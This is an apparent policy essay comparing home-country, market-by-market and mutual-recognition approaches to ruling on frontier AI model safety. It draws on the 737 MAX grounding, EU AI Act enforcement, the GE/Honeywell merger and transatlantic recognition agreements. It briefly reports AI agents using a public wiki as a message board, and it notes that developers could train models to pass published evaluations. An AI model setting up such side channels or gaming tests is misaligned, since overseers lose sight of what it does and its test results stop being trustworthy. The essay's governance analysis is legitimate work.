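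The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it the same month. The aircraft had a new software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a false reading triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. The same failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157 people on 10 March 2019.

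China grounded the aircraft on 11 March. That day the FAA told other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. Singapore, Australia and Britain acted on 12 March, followed by the EU as a whole. That evening the FAA's acting head said that his agency had found no basis for a grounding and that no foreign authority had supplied data to justify one. Canada closed its airspace to the aircraft on 13 March, and the United States grounded it a few hours later, citing evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data that linked the two accidents.

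The FAA's decision after the first accident matters far more than those two days, which did not cause another crash. In December 2018 the agency's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had by then issued a warning and instructions for pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing reworked the software. Most of the world was relying on the FAA's judgement, so other authorities repeated its mistake and let the aircraft fly too.

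Two later inquiries explained how that judgement went wrong. A review panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, and in September 2020 the House transport committee criticized the resulting conflicts of interest and gave examples of FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

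When Boeing had a fix, foreign authorities no longer relied on the FAA's judgment alone. EASA had told the FAA in 2019 that it would approve the design changes itself and carry out a wider review.

| Authority | Grounded | Cleared to return | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Boeing's design changes and new pilot training; Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023 |
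| EU | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | The American changes, a way for pilots to stop a false stall warning, and a temporary ban on using the autopilot for some precise landings |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | The American changes, a procedure to silence a false stall warning, and extra training |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | New software that compares two sensors, rewiring, sensor checks and simulator training |

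The fix was much the same everywhere, but the authorities reached their decisions more than a year apart. Safety may not explain the whole gap. China's relations with the United States were poor at the time, and an outsider cannot tell how much of China's delay was technical. A host country can be cautious for political reasons or to help its own aircraft industry, and a home country can be confident for the same reasons.

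The Boeing case supports relying on an AI developer's home country more for requiring fixes than for judging safety. Every country's return of the aircraft to service depended on changes that the FAA had required Boeing to make. The United States, as the state of design, was therefore indispensable to the remedy, but its clearance of the aircraft deserved much less deference. Similarly, a country could accept that only the US government can make an American developer fix or stop a model and still decline to treat a CAISI clearance as proof of safety.

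### Risks that fall on other countries

The people on the Ethiopian flight came from more than 30 countries, and most of those countries had taken no part in certifying the aircraft. Letting the developer's home country decide for AI would create the same problem on a larger scale. A country that distrusts an aircraft can close its airspace, which protects at least the people below and the passengers on its own routes. But banning an AI model gives a country little protection against someone who uses a model sold in another country to design a pathogen or attack a hospital's computers.

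A false alarm would also affect users in other countries. The June order cut off access to two models everywhere, including for allies who, according to Axios, had relied on them for cyber defence. When Commerce eased the order, American organizations got Mythos 5 back first. Other governments had neither assessed the danger nor agreed to lose access as a precaution.

Supporters of home-country rule can reply that the home country shares the danger. A pandemic that started abroad would probably reach the United States, so Washington has its own reasons to take biological findings seriously. This reply is weaker for cyber attacks, because a government with early access can repair its own systems while its allies remain exposed. The September request appears to have been made with that order in mind.

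Other countries could contribute evidence even if the home country makes the ruling. Foreign institutes would test the model before release, and the home government would have to answer their findings in writing. The home institute may well need the help, since the country with the power to give orders may not be the one able to run the best tests. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by The Next Web, believes that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

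Washington may resist even this limited role. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a similar shift of decisions about access from open politics into national security. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that people in Britain feared only Washington would review frontier models. McBride's argument may predict American policy well, but it gives other countries no reason to think that American findings are more accurate than their own.

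### The home country's stake in the result

A home country gains tax revenue, jobs and military advantage when its developers succeed, so it has a reason to set thresholds high or interpret ambiguous results in their favor. The June executive order expresses this interest directly, committing the administration to American "global AI dominance" and rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The FAA's record with Boeing shows that such pressure can affect even an experienced safety regulator.

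A home government can be strict with its own developers, as the United States was in June. It restricted two of the best models from its leading company when no other government had acted, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to limit another model. A government that fears attacks on its own networks, or the loss of its technology to rivals, has reasons to be strict that may outweigh its commercial reasons to be lenient.

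Some critics doubt that safety was the main motive for the export order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the order continued this feud. Kessler's testimony contradicts that, and no public document proves it. But Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things, which leaves open why Commerce singled out these two models.

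Four members of Congress, two from each party, put that question to the commerce secretary on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked which technical evaluations the order was based on, who had carried them out, whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. Any foreign government asked to accept an American ruling would want the same answers, because without them it could not tell whether the ruling was sound or was meant to favour or punish a developer.

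The home country can therefore best answer the charge of self-interest by changing its procedure. It could publish its thresholds in advance, give reasons for each ruling, apply one standard to all developers and allow an appeal. Anthropic asked for much of this on the day of the order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would make a biased ruling easier to detect and challenge, although the home country would still have an interest in the result.

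A home-country rule must also work when the developer is based outside the United States. If the US ruling on GPT-5.6 binds everyone, China's ruling on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, should too. The American framework does not reach Chinese developers, according to an industry adviser in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and CAISI tests Chinese models itself. The United States is unlikely to accept a Chinese clearance as final for a model that Americans can use, and it would then struggle to explain why other countries should accept an American one.

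## The case for each market ruling for itself, as the EU does

The third answer is that each market should rule for itself, because whoever bears the risk of a product may set the terms for its entry, wherever its maker built it. Governments already treat medicines, cars and food this way. An American drug company cannot sell a pill in France with only an American approval, and few people see that as an affront to American sovereignty.

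One argument for this approach is accountability. Europeans cannot vote out an American official who clears a dangerous model, but they elect the governments and parliament that choose the European Commission. Separate judgements are also less likely to all be wrong at once. Most countries relied on the FAA after the first 737 MAX crash and so shared its mistake. Finally, a country can close its own market without a treaty.

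In the example of the three institutes, nobody would have to decide which one was right, which makes the approach easy to run. But if the third institute's alarm is justified, anyone who wants to make a weapon can still buy the model in the other two markets.

### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act is the fullest version of this approach now in force. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act and marks the changes of July 2026. Article 2 covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it there in the course of business, even free of charge. Before doing so, a developer from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps the model's technical documents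 for ten years and cooperates with the AI Office. If it believes that the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for models, so a developer gets one European ruling instead of 27. For finished AI products, national authorities act separately at first, and the Act has a procedure for settling their disagreements. If one country restricts a risky product and nobody objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified and the other countries must also take suitable measures. If another national authority objects, the Commission decides within six months of the original notice, and every member state must follow its decision. The EU therefore makes its own rulings on foreign products but requires its members to settle their disagreements.

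The Act places its heaviest duties on systemic-risk models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By outside estimates, GPT-4 probably passed that mark in 2023, and developers have since far exceeded it.

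The Commission has to establish whether a model is among the best in the world, which might be true of a model with no dangerous ability. This test is therefore not a capability threshold in the usual sense, which would concern a particular dangerous ability. A mediocre model with one dangerous skill might not meet this test, but the Act partly covers that gap by allowing the Commission to designate further models itself.

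The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. Since developers plan their computing budgets in advance, many should know before training ends that their model will meet the condition. With its notification, a developer may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Commission guidelines of July 2025, summarized in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), require the developer to base this argument on the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the top tier.

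The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) reproduces the Act's criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the computation used in training. The Commission must also consider the kinds of input and output a model handles (such as biological sequences), its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Another criterion is the model's reach, and the Commission presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

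Developers of systemic-risk models must test them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyber attacks. Classifying a model as a systemic risk does not by itself keep it off the market.

### From an alert to a recall

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel may alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the top tier. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to. It appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

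The Commission can first ask the developer for documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can test the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also test a systemic-risk model to investigate that risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests.

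The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before each of these steps, and also before the European Commission asks for safeguards or a recall. If the developer offers in the latter talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A case could therefore end in a settlement without the Commission ruling that the model was too dangerous to sell.

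The European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access for an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

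A developer with sales of €40 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion. The fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so it weighs less on a fast-growing company. Such a company might rather pay than hand over a model it expects to fail the evaluation, although the refusal would look suspicious and the Commission could still act against the model.

The July 2026 amendment did not change these powers over models. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes targeted changes to ease problems in applying the Act, such as late technical standards for high-risk AI products. The Commission's updated text marks no change to Articles 51, 52, 91, 92, 93 or 101, and Article 90 also appears unchanged. The amendment did give the AI Office more power over certain finished AI systems, for which it can now carry out on-site inspections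 and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. The articles on models contain no comparable power to inspect a developer's premises.

### A model below the compute presumption

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the number that triggers the presumption. The model writes passable prose and code, so it counts as general-purpose, but it is unusually good at designing biological sequences. The developer decides that the model does not match the most advanced models overall, so it does not notify the Commission. CAISI tests the model and raises no objection. The developer then sells the model to European laboratories.

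Members of the scientific panel see published test results that worry them, and the panel sends an alert. The AI Office informs the member-state board, asks the developer for its own biology tests and requests access to the model to run others. The developer's lawyers might resist, because Article 92 mentions investigations of systemic risk only for models already in the top tier, and this one is not. The Commission could reply that an alert entitles it to use all its investigative powers to assess the matter. No court has yet ruled on this question.

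If the tests confirm the panel's suspicion, the Commission can designate the model even though the developer did not report it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, states that the Commission may designate models it did not know about or that developers failed to report. The low compute figure counts in the developer's favour, but the biology results and the number of European customers may count against it.

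The developer now has all the duties of the top tier, but it can go on selling the model. After six months it can ask the Commission to reconsider, if it has detailed new reasons, and it must wait another six months if the Commission refuses. It can also sue, though the designation would normally stand while the case continued. A developer can replace a model in six months, so it would gain more by arguing its case before the designation.

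If further tests raised serious and substantiated concern, the Commission could request better filters or ask the developer to take the model off the European market. CAISI's clearance would not prevent any of this. The Commission could treat the clearance as evidence, and the Act allows it to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable agreement, but it has no duty to defer to them.

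### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit of that size could examine a few models closely but would struggle to test every major release in depth, so it will have to rely heavily on developers' own documents, outside experts or other institutes' results.

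The Commission has been cautious so far. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission) calls technical discussions with developers the Commission's "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. According to news agency reports compiled in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 developers in late August. Some concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. Most went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

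The Commission also confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly, so the date would help show whether the company had reported it without undue delay. Four days later a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. There is no public record of a recall or a fine under these powers.

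The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has gained access to some of the strongest models. OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra, among others, and by 10 September it was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the three-month delay from the model's release to selected partners in June. The American export order explains only a few weeks of that delay. Anthropic had already released a successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September.

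ENISA obtained Mythos 5 through negotiation. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention a formal demand. The Commission may not have been able to make one, because its powers depend on a model being on the EU market and Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5 only to approved partners. If none of them was in the EU, the Act probably gave the Commission no right to test the model. The Commission declined to say which versions were available in Europe, so outsiders cannot check. The EU therefore depended on the developer's consent, much as Britain did, for access to the model whose hacking abilities most worried Brussels.

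The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December, and it has not announced any designations. The lack of designations means little, because the largest models enter the top tier through notification. But without the list, other countries' institutes cannot tell which models the Commission has classified, or which developers have persuaded it to make an exception.

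### Models that never reach the European market

The EU could do very little about a model that an American company trains and uses only internally, to write code and run experiments for the next model. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for such work. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* also concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

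The Commission could try to get around this by citing Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text. The recital exempts a company's own model only if the company uses it for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission might therefore argue that the Act covers an internal model that is essential to a product for European customers. But a recital can only help to interpret the articles, which clearly exclude development work, so the company would have a strong defence.

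Accidents may give the EU another way to apply its rules. The exclusion for research does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so if a company's agents accidentally access European websites during an experiment, the company may be unable to claim the exclusion for the whole experiment. However, the drafters had planned trials in mind, and a court might not count an accident as real-world testing.

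The Commission has more influence over companies that already sell in Europe. They must address systemic risks from a marketed model's development as well as its use, and protect that model's infrastructure even if the data centre is in Texas. The AI Office can therefore ask how a company trained and secured its current product. It may learn something about how the company handles the next one, but it still has no power to stop the next training run.

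The EU could threaten to keep the finished model out of Europe, but a company that never planned to sell the model would lose nothing. The internal models that raise the most concern may be the ones companies don't plan to sell, because a company can profit from a model that automates its research without offering it to customers.

### The GE/Honeywell merger

One market's refusal does sometimes block a deal worldwide. In October 2000 General Electric agreed to buy Honeywell, another American company, for more than $40 billion. GE made jet engines and owned a large aircraft-leasing business, while Honeywell made cockpit electronics, other aircraft equipment and smaller engines. The US Justice Department cleared the deal in May 2001, after the companies agreed to sell Honeywell's military helicopter engine business and to let another firm compete in some engine maintenance. The European Commission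 prohibited the deal on 3 July, and the merger did not go ahead.

The two authorities examined the same companies and largely the same markets. American officials thought that airlines would benefit if the merged company sold engines and electronics together at a discount. The Commission feared that these discounts, along with GE's financial strength and its leasing business, would drive out competitors and leave airlines worse off later. They disagreed mainly about what counts as harm and how far to trust a forecast. Two AI institutes could disagree in the same way about a model that gives novices modest help.

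The Commission could not undo a merger under American law, but it could heavily fine a merged company that did business in Europe. GE and Honeywell could not merge only in the United States, because Honeywell could have only one owner. They also could not realistically give up their European customers, who included Airbus and many airlines. They abandoned the deal everywhere, even though American regulators had cleared it.

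Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the spread of European rules through global markets "the Brussels effect". It requires, among other things, a market too valuable to abandon and a product or business that a company cannot easily split by region. The GE deal met both.

The case also shows how long a mistake can last. In December 2005, more than four years after the prohibition, a European court upheld it because the companies' businesses overlapped in certain engine markets. But the court found that the Commission had not proved its theory about combined discounts, the part American officials had criticized most strongly. Even a complete win for GE would have come too late to save the deal. A false alarm about an AI model could do damage much faster, since a developer can lose its lead in a delay of a few months.

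An AI developer can usually divide its market more easily than GE could. It can offer a model through its own servers in the United States and Japan and block customers in Europe (geoblocking). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in June, but checking which country they are in is much easier. Some people would get around the block, but most businesses would not build products on a model they could not lawfully buy.

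Other European demands are harder to confine to Europe. If the Commission wanted a developer to remove certain biological data before training, the developer would probably do so for every market, because training a second model would be very expensive. A filter added after training costs less to vary, so the developer could use it only in Europe. Once a developer publishes a model's weights openly online, it cannot limit a version to one region.

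An outright ban on a model may have less influence abroad than a requirement to change it. A developer that changes its model to sell in Europe may make the same change everywhere, but a developer that is banned from selling there has no reason to alter the version it sells elsewhere. The Commission could decide for the world only if losing Europe's roughly 450 million people would cost the developer more than withholding the model everywhere. That seems unlikely for a model that gives its owner a large lead over competitors.

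### American objections and the European reply

American officials object to European control over companies that are mostly American. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening the rules on its technology companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminated against those companies. The charge of bias is hard to dismiss entirely, because a phrase like "serious and substantiated concern" leaves the Commission room to be harsher when trade relations are bad.

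The Commission replied to Trump that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate business on its own territory. The AI Act applies the same rules to European developers, such as the French company Mistral, and gives foreign companies the same hearings and access to the courts. The United States did something similar with less procedure when its June order cut off European users, who had no say. The EU has the stronger argument on the right to make a separate ruling, because Washington claims that right for itself.

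Washington's stronger objection is that the EU may not be able to judge these models well. The AI Office has a small evaluation unit, and EU institutions hold far less secret intelligence than the American government. A regulator with little evidence may stop a safe model out of caution or let a dangerous one through because it cannot justify stopping it. But developers and the US government control much of the access European evaluators need, so they cannot reasonably withhold a model and then fault the Commission for knowing too little about it.

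Another objection is that every extra evaluator is another place from which a model or a dangerous test result could leak. The Act limits this risk by requiring authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it when they have finished. Under Article 92, the European Commission can also test a model through an online interface, so the weights may never have to leave the developer's servers. Testing this way does less to protect test results, which can be dangerous in themselves if they reveal how to get past a safeguard.

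The EU has no good solution yet to duplicated testing. If every market requires its own tests, a developer may have to support a dozen evaluations of one model, and the institutes will compete for the few specialists who can run them. Countries with small markets may have neither the staff to test a model nor the buying power to make a developer wait. Article 39 of the Act lets foreign bodies assess high-risk AI systems under an agreement with the EU, but it does not cover the Commission's evaluations of general-purpose models.

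## The case for mutual recognition of test results

Under the fourth answer, usually called mutual recognition, one trusted body would test the model and every participating country would accept the result. This would remove most of the repeated testing that separate national rulings require.

The best argument for mutual recognition is that it would free skilled testers, who are scarce, to examine new models instead of repeating another institute's work. Fewer tests would also lower the risk of leaks. Countries without their own institute would get some protection, and developers would know in advance which test they had to pass.

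Mutual recognition saves work by removing repeat tests, but a repeat test can catch a danger that the first one missed. In the example of the three institutes, the third raised an alarm only because it ran its own tests. If it had agreed to accept the home institute's results, nobody would have raised one. That would have saved time and money if the alarm was false, but it would have put a dangerous model on sale if the alarm was true.

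Governments have used mutual recognition for decades, for products from chemicals to boats. Most of their agreements cover much less than the name suggests.

### From accepting data to accepting foreign rules

The most limited form of mutual recognition is accepting another country's test data. Under the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), regulators must accept a chemical safety study from any participating country if the laboratory used the OECD's test methods, of which there are more than 160, and followed its principles of good laboratory practice. Those principles require each study to have a written plan, one responsible director, and quality checks by people who did not conduct it.

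The OECD sums up the system as "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere". Acceptance "for assessment" leaves each country to decide which data to demand and what the results mean, so two regulators can read the same study and reach opposite rulings. All 38 OECD members and seven other countries take part, and the OECD's *Testing of chemicals* estimates that even this limited acceptance saves about €309 million a year.

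Chemical companies often commission the studies themselves, so the system relies on inspecting laboratories rather than excluding companies from testing. Each country monitors its own laboratories, and the OECD evaluates each country's monitoring programme on site every ten years. Non-member countries join provisionally until their programmes pass. A similar system for AI could accept a developer's own test data on comparable terms.

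A country can also accept that a foreign laboratory is competent. National accreditation bodies check laboratories against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and check one another under an arrangement that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) started in 2000. Accreditation shows that a laboratory can measure the lead in a toy correctly, but it does not set the limit on lead. Regulators need not use the laboratory's report unless their own law provides for it.

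Governments can go further by accepting each other's certificates. Under the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998), American bodies could test, inspect or certify American products against European rules, and European authorities would accept the result. European bodies could do the same for exports to the United States. Neither side accepted the other's standards. Each regulator could still ban or recall a product it found dangerous, but had to give the other side its reasons within 15 days.

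In the broadest form of mutual recognition, a country accepts the exporting country's own rules. With some exceptions, goods that can lawfully be sold in Australia can also be sold in New Zealand, and vice versa, even where the two countries' standards differ. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found only two broad schemes of this kind, the one between Australia and New Zealand and the EU's internal market. Both join economies that were already closely integrated.

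Australia and New Zealand exclude some products from mutual recognition, such as medicines, hazardous substances, industrial chemicals and road vehicles. So two countries that trust each other about as much as any in the world still judge many dangerous products separately. When a new disagreement arises, a government can temporarily exempt a product, and a joint council of ministers must then decide whether to set a common standard. A two-thirds vote of the council binds all the participating governments.

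These forms of recognition would lead to different results in the example of the three institutes. If the countries accepted only data, each institute would have to consider the others' results, including the alarm, but could still rule as it liked. If they accepted certificates, the home institute would test the model against the third country's threshold, and the third country would admit the model based on that test. If they accepted one another's rules, the model could go on sale in the third country if it was lawful at home. That comes close to home-country rule, except that the third country would have agreed to it and could expect the same treatment for its own models.

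### The EU-US agreement, sector by sector

The European Union and the United States spent four years negotiating the 1998 agreement, with strong support from business leaders on both sides. It had a separate annex for each of six sectors, and the results differed greatly between sectors.

| Sector | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | In operation from December 2000 | A global market that relied more and more on international standards |
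| Electromagnetic interference | In operation from December 2000 | Light requirements that both sides could check |
| Leisure boats | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 | The EU added noise and emission rules that the annex did not cover |
| Electrical safety | Never in operation; the EU suspended it in 2003 | The American regulator would not rely on European reviews of laboratories |
| Medical devices | Lapsed in 2003 without coming into operation | Different views of risk, and unfinished work to build confidence |
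| Inspections of drug factories | Not in operation until a new annex took effect in 2017 | The first attempt stalled over whether the two systems were equivalent |

By Correia de Brito and colleagues' count, the annexes that worked covered only about a fifth of the trade the negotiators had meant to cover. Recognition was easy to achieve for lightly regulated products, whose exporters needed it least. The EU soon let telecoms equipment manufacturers declare their own compliance, which made foreign certificates much less important. Large exporters often preferred testers who already knew their products.

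Electrical safety shows how an agreement can fail after both governments have signed it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, required an approved laboratory to test electrical equipment. The agreement's electrical safety annex committed OSHA to rely on European authorities for on-site reviews of European laboratories. Those authorities then sent OSHA applications from 15 countries, largely in languages other than English. OSHA rejected several of them, citing language and missing information. It also insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, and from October 2000 it charged for the work.

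In January 2003 the EU suspended its side of the annex. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) cited the American failure to follow the agreed procedures and OSHA's failure to rely on European on-site assessments. The EU was right on the text of the annex. But OSHA had promised to trust reviewers whose work it had little way to judge, and American workers would have borne the risk if those reviewers were careless.

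The EU later asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations, as European regulators do. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*, OSHA refused partly because it lacked the powers such a system needs, including the power to recall and ban products. A regulator can safely check less before a sale if it can act quickly afterwards. The AI Office has such powers over AI models on the EU market, while UK AISI and CAISI have none of their own.

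Trade officials had led the negotiations, but safety regulators had to carry out the result. An official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, said the agency would not compromise its health mission to improve the balance of trade. The FDA also complained that it had too little money for the extra work. In 2004 the European Commission concluded that such agreements were no longer worth negotiating unless the two sides had first aligned their rules. It added that political agreements could not guarantee action by an independent agency.

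The two sides' April 2004 agreement on ships' equipment, which covers 49 types of product, was relatively easy to conclude because both already followed rules from the International Maritime Organization. Golberg, in *Giving Regulatory Cooperation a Reality Check*, also lists aviation and organic farming among the transatlantic agreements with good results.

The 1998 agreement between the European Community and the United States set out what would happen if one side lost confidence in a laboratory. The doubting side had to give written reasons, and the laboratory could reply. If a sectoral committee and then a joint committee each failed to agree within ten days, the doubting side could have the laboratory suspended. The laboratory's earlier results would normally still count unless a regulator objected on grounds such as health or safety. A similar clause would suit AI well because it would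 let a country return to its own tests within weeks if it came to doubt a foreign institute.

### Why drug-factory inspections succeeded

The 1998 agreement gave the FDA and its European counterparts three years to establish that their systems for inspecting drug factories were equivalent, but they did not manage it. The FDA wanted to examine each member state's laws and practices, and to train and inspect alongside its officials, before it would trust their reports.

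In May 2014 the regulators started again by gathering evidence about the inspectors. EU countries audit one another's inspectorates, with auditors from two countries examining the inspectorate of a third. FDA staff observed 14 of these audits, according to Pharma's Almanac in *FDA, EMA Complete Mutual Recognition Journey*. The Europeans also assessed the FDA and confirmed in June 2017 that its inspections matched their own.

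The new annex took effect on 1 November 2017, but only for countries the FDA had already approved. The FDA assessed the others one at a time. According to RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact*, the agreement might have ended if the FDA had not finished by 15 July 2019. It approved Slovakia, the last country, on 11 July. Assessing all 28 EU members took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* (2019).

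The FDA could also trust some inspectorates more than others. For human medicines, it accepts Slovak inspections only for chemically made active ingredients in oral drugs, and only if the factory makes a single product. It accepts Maltese inspections for most human medicines but not for sterile or biological ones, according to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. An all-or-nothing agreement would have forced it either to exclude those countries or to accept work it doubted.

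Both sides kept the right to inspect in the other's territory at any time. But the FDA cut its routine surveillance inspections in the EU by 25 per cent in 2019, according to its annual report, quoted in the trade article *MRA*. Regulators could then send inspectors to riskier factories, many of them elsewhere in the world. So each side had a practical reason to make the agreement work, which OSHA never had.

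The success has limits. Human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma were still outside the agreement in June 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The trade article *Despite MRA* reports a hold on plans to include the inspections that regulators carry out before approving a new drug. The agreement covers only how factories make drugs, so the FDA and EMA still decide separately whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell.

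Consumer groups had wanted that boundary from the start. TACD, a transatlantic network of such groups, argued in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) that recognition should never extend to product approvals, because it would transfer a government's authority to foreign regulators or private bodies. TACD also warned that such agreements could make it harder for either side to improve its procedures. That objection is serious for AI, where a test that was hard in January may be too easy by June. The OECD limits this problem for chemicals by amending its test methods almost every year.

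AI institutes could adopt similar audits. UK AISI staff could watch CAISI prepare and run a biology test, read its records and question its choices, and CAISI staff could do the same in London. The joint tests of late 2024 compared the two institutes' results, but results alone do not show how hard each team tried to draw out a model's abilities. A failed task could reflect a real limit in the model or testers who gave up too soon.

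### Security products and secret tests

Security product testing may be the closest older parallel to testing a model for dangerous abilities. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. Laboratories test the products under the supervision of a national authority, which often has links to an intelligence agency. Certificates can carry an assurance level from 1 to 7, which reflects how deeply the testers examined the product. About 30 countries, including the United States, belong to an arrangement for recognizing the certificates.

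At first the members recognized certificates up to level 4, but in 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2. They still accept certificates up to level 4 if the laboratory tested the product against a detailed specification the members developed together. The reform was meant to make results more comparable and easier to reproduce. Members may refuse a certificate if they need the product to protect classified information.

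At level 2, testers rely heavily on the manufacturer's documents, look for known weaknesses and try fairly simple attacks. Two competent laboratories should get similar results. At higher levels, testers study the design and source code more closely and mount harder attacks, so the result depends more on their ingenuity. National agencies may also know attack methods that they will not describe to other members. A country that accepts a higher-level certificate has to trust skills and knowledge that it cannot examine.

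Tests of AI models for biological and cyber dangers have the same problem, often more severely. Their results depend on elicitation. If an institute published its tasks, it might help someone build a weapon, and developers could train models to pass. Some of CAISI's tests are classified. A foreign government might learn that a model had passed without learning which tasks it faced, how long the testers worked, or which tools they gave it. That is too little to justify the government dropping its own test.

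If AI testing followed the Common Criteria, countries would recognize one another's results on standard, unclassified tests and keep their secret tests to themselves. Developers would repeat fewer tests, but the secret ones may matter most for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons.

A small group of countries could go further. Several European countries have recognized certificates above level 4 for smart cards and similar devices. Their specialists in that field share attack methods in confidence and rate each attack's difficulty on a common scale. Britain and the United States already share a great deal of intelligence and could build something similar for AI. Such an arrangement would be harder to extend to the AI Office, which serves 27 countries and has fewer secrets to offer in return.

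### Reliance without a treaty

A country can use foreign results without promising to accept them. Regulators call this reliance. It requires no negotiation or reciprocity, and the country keeps the final decision.

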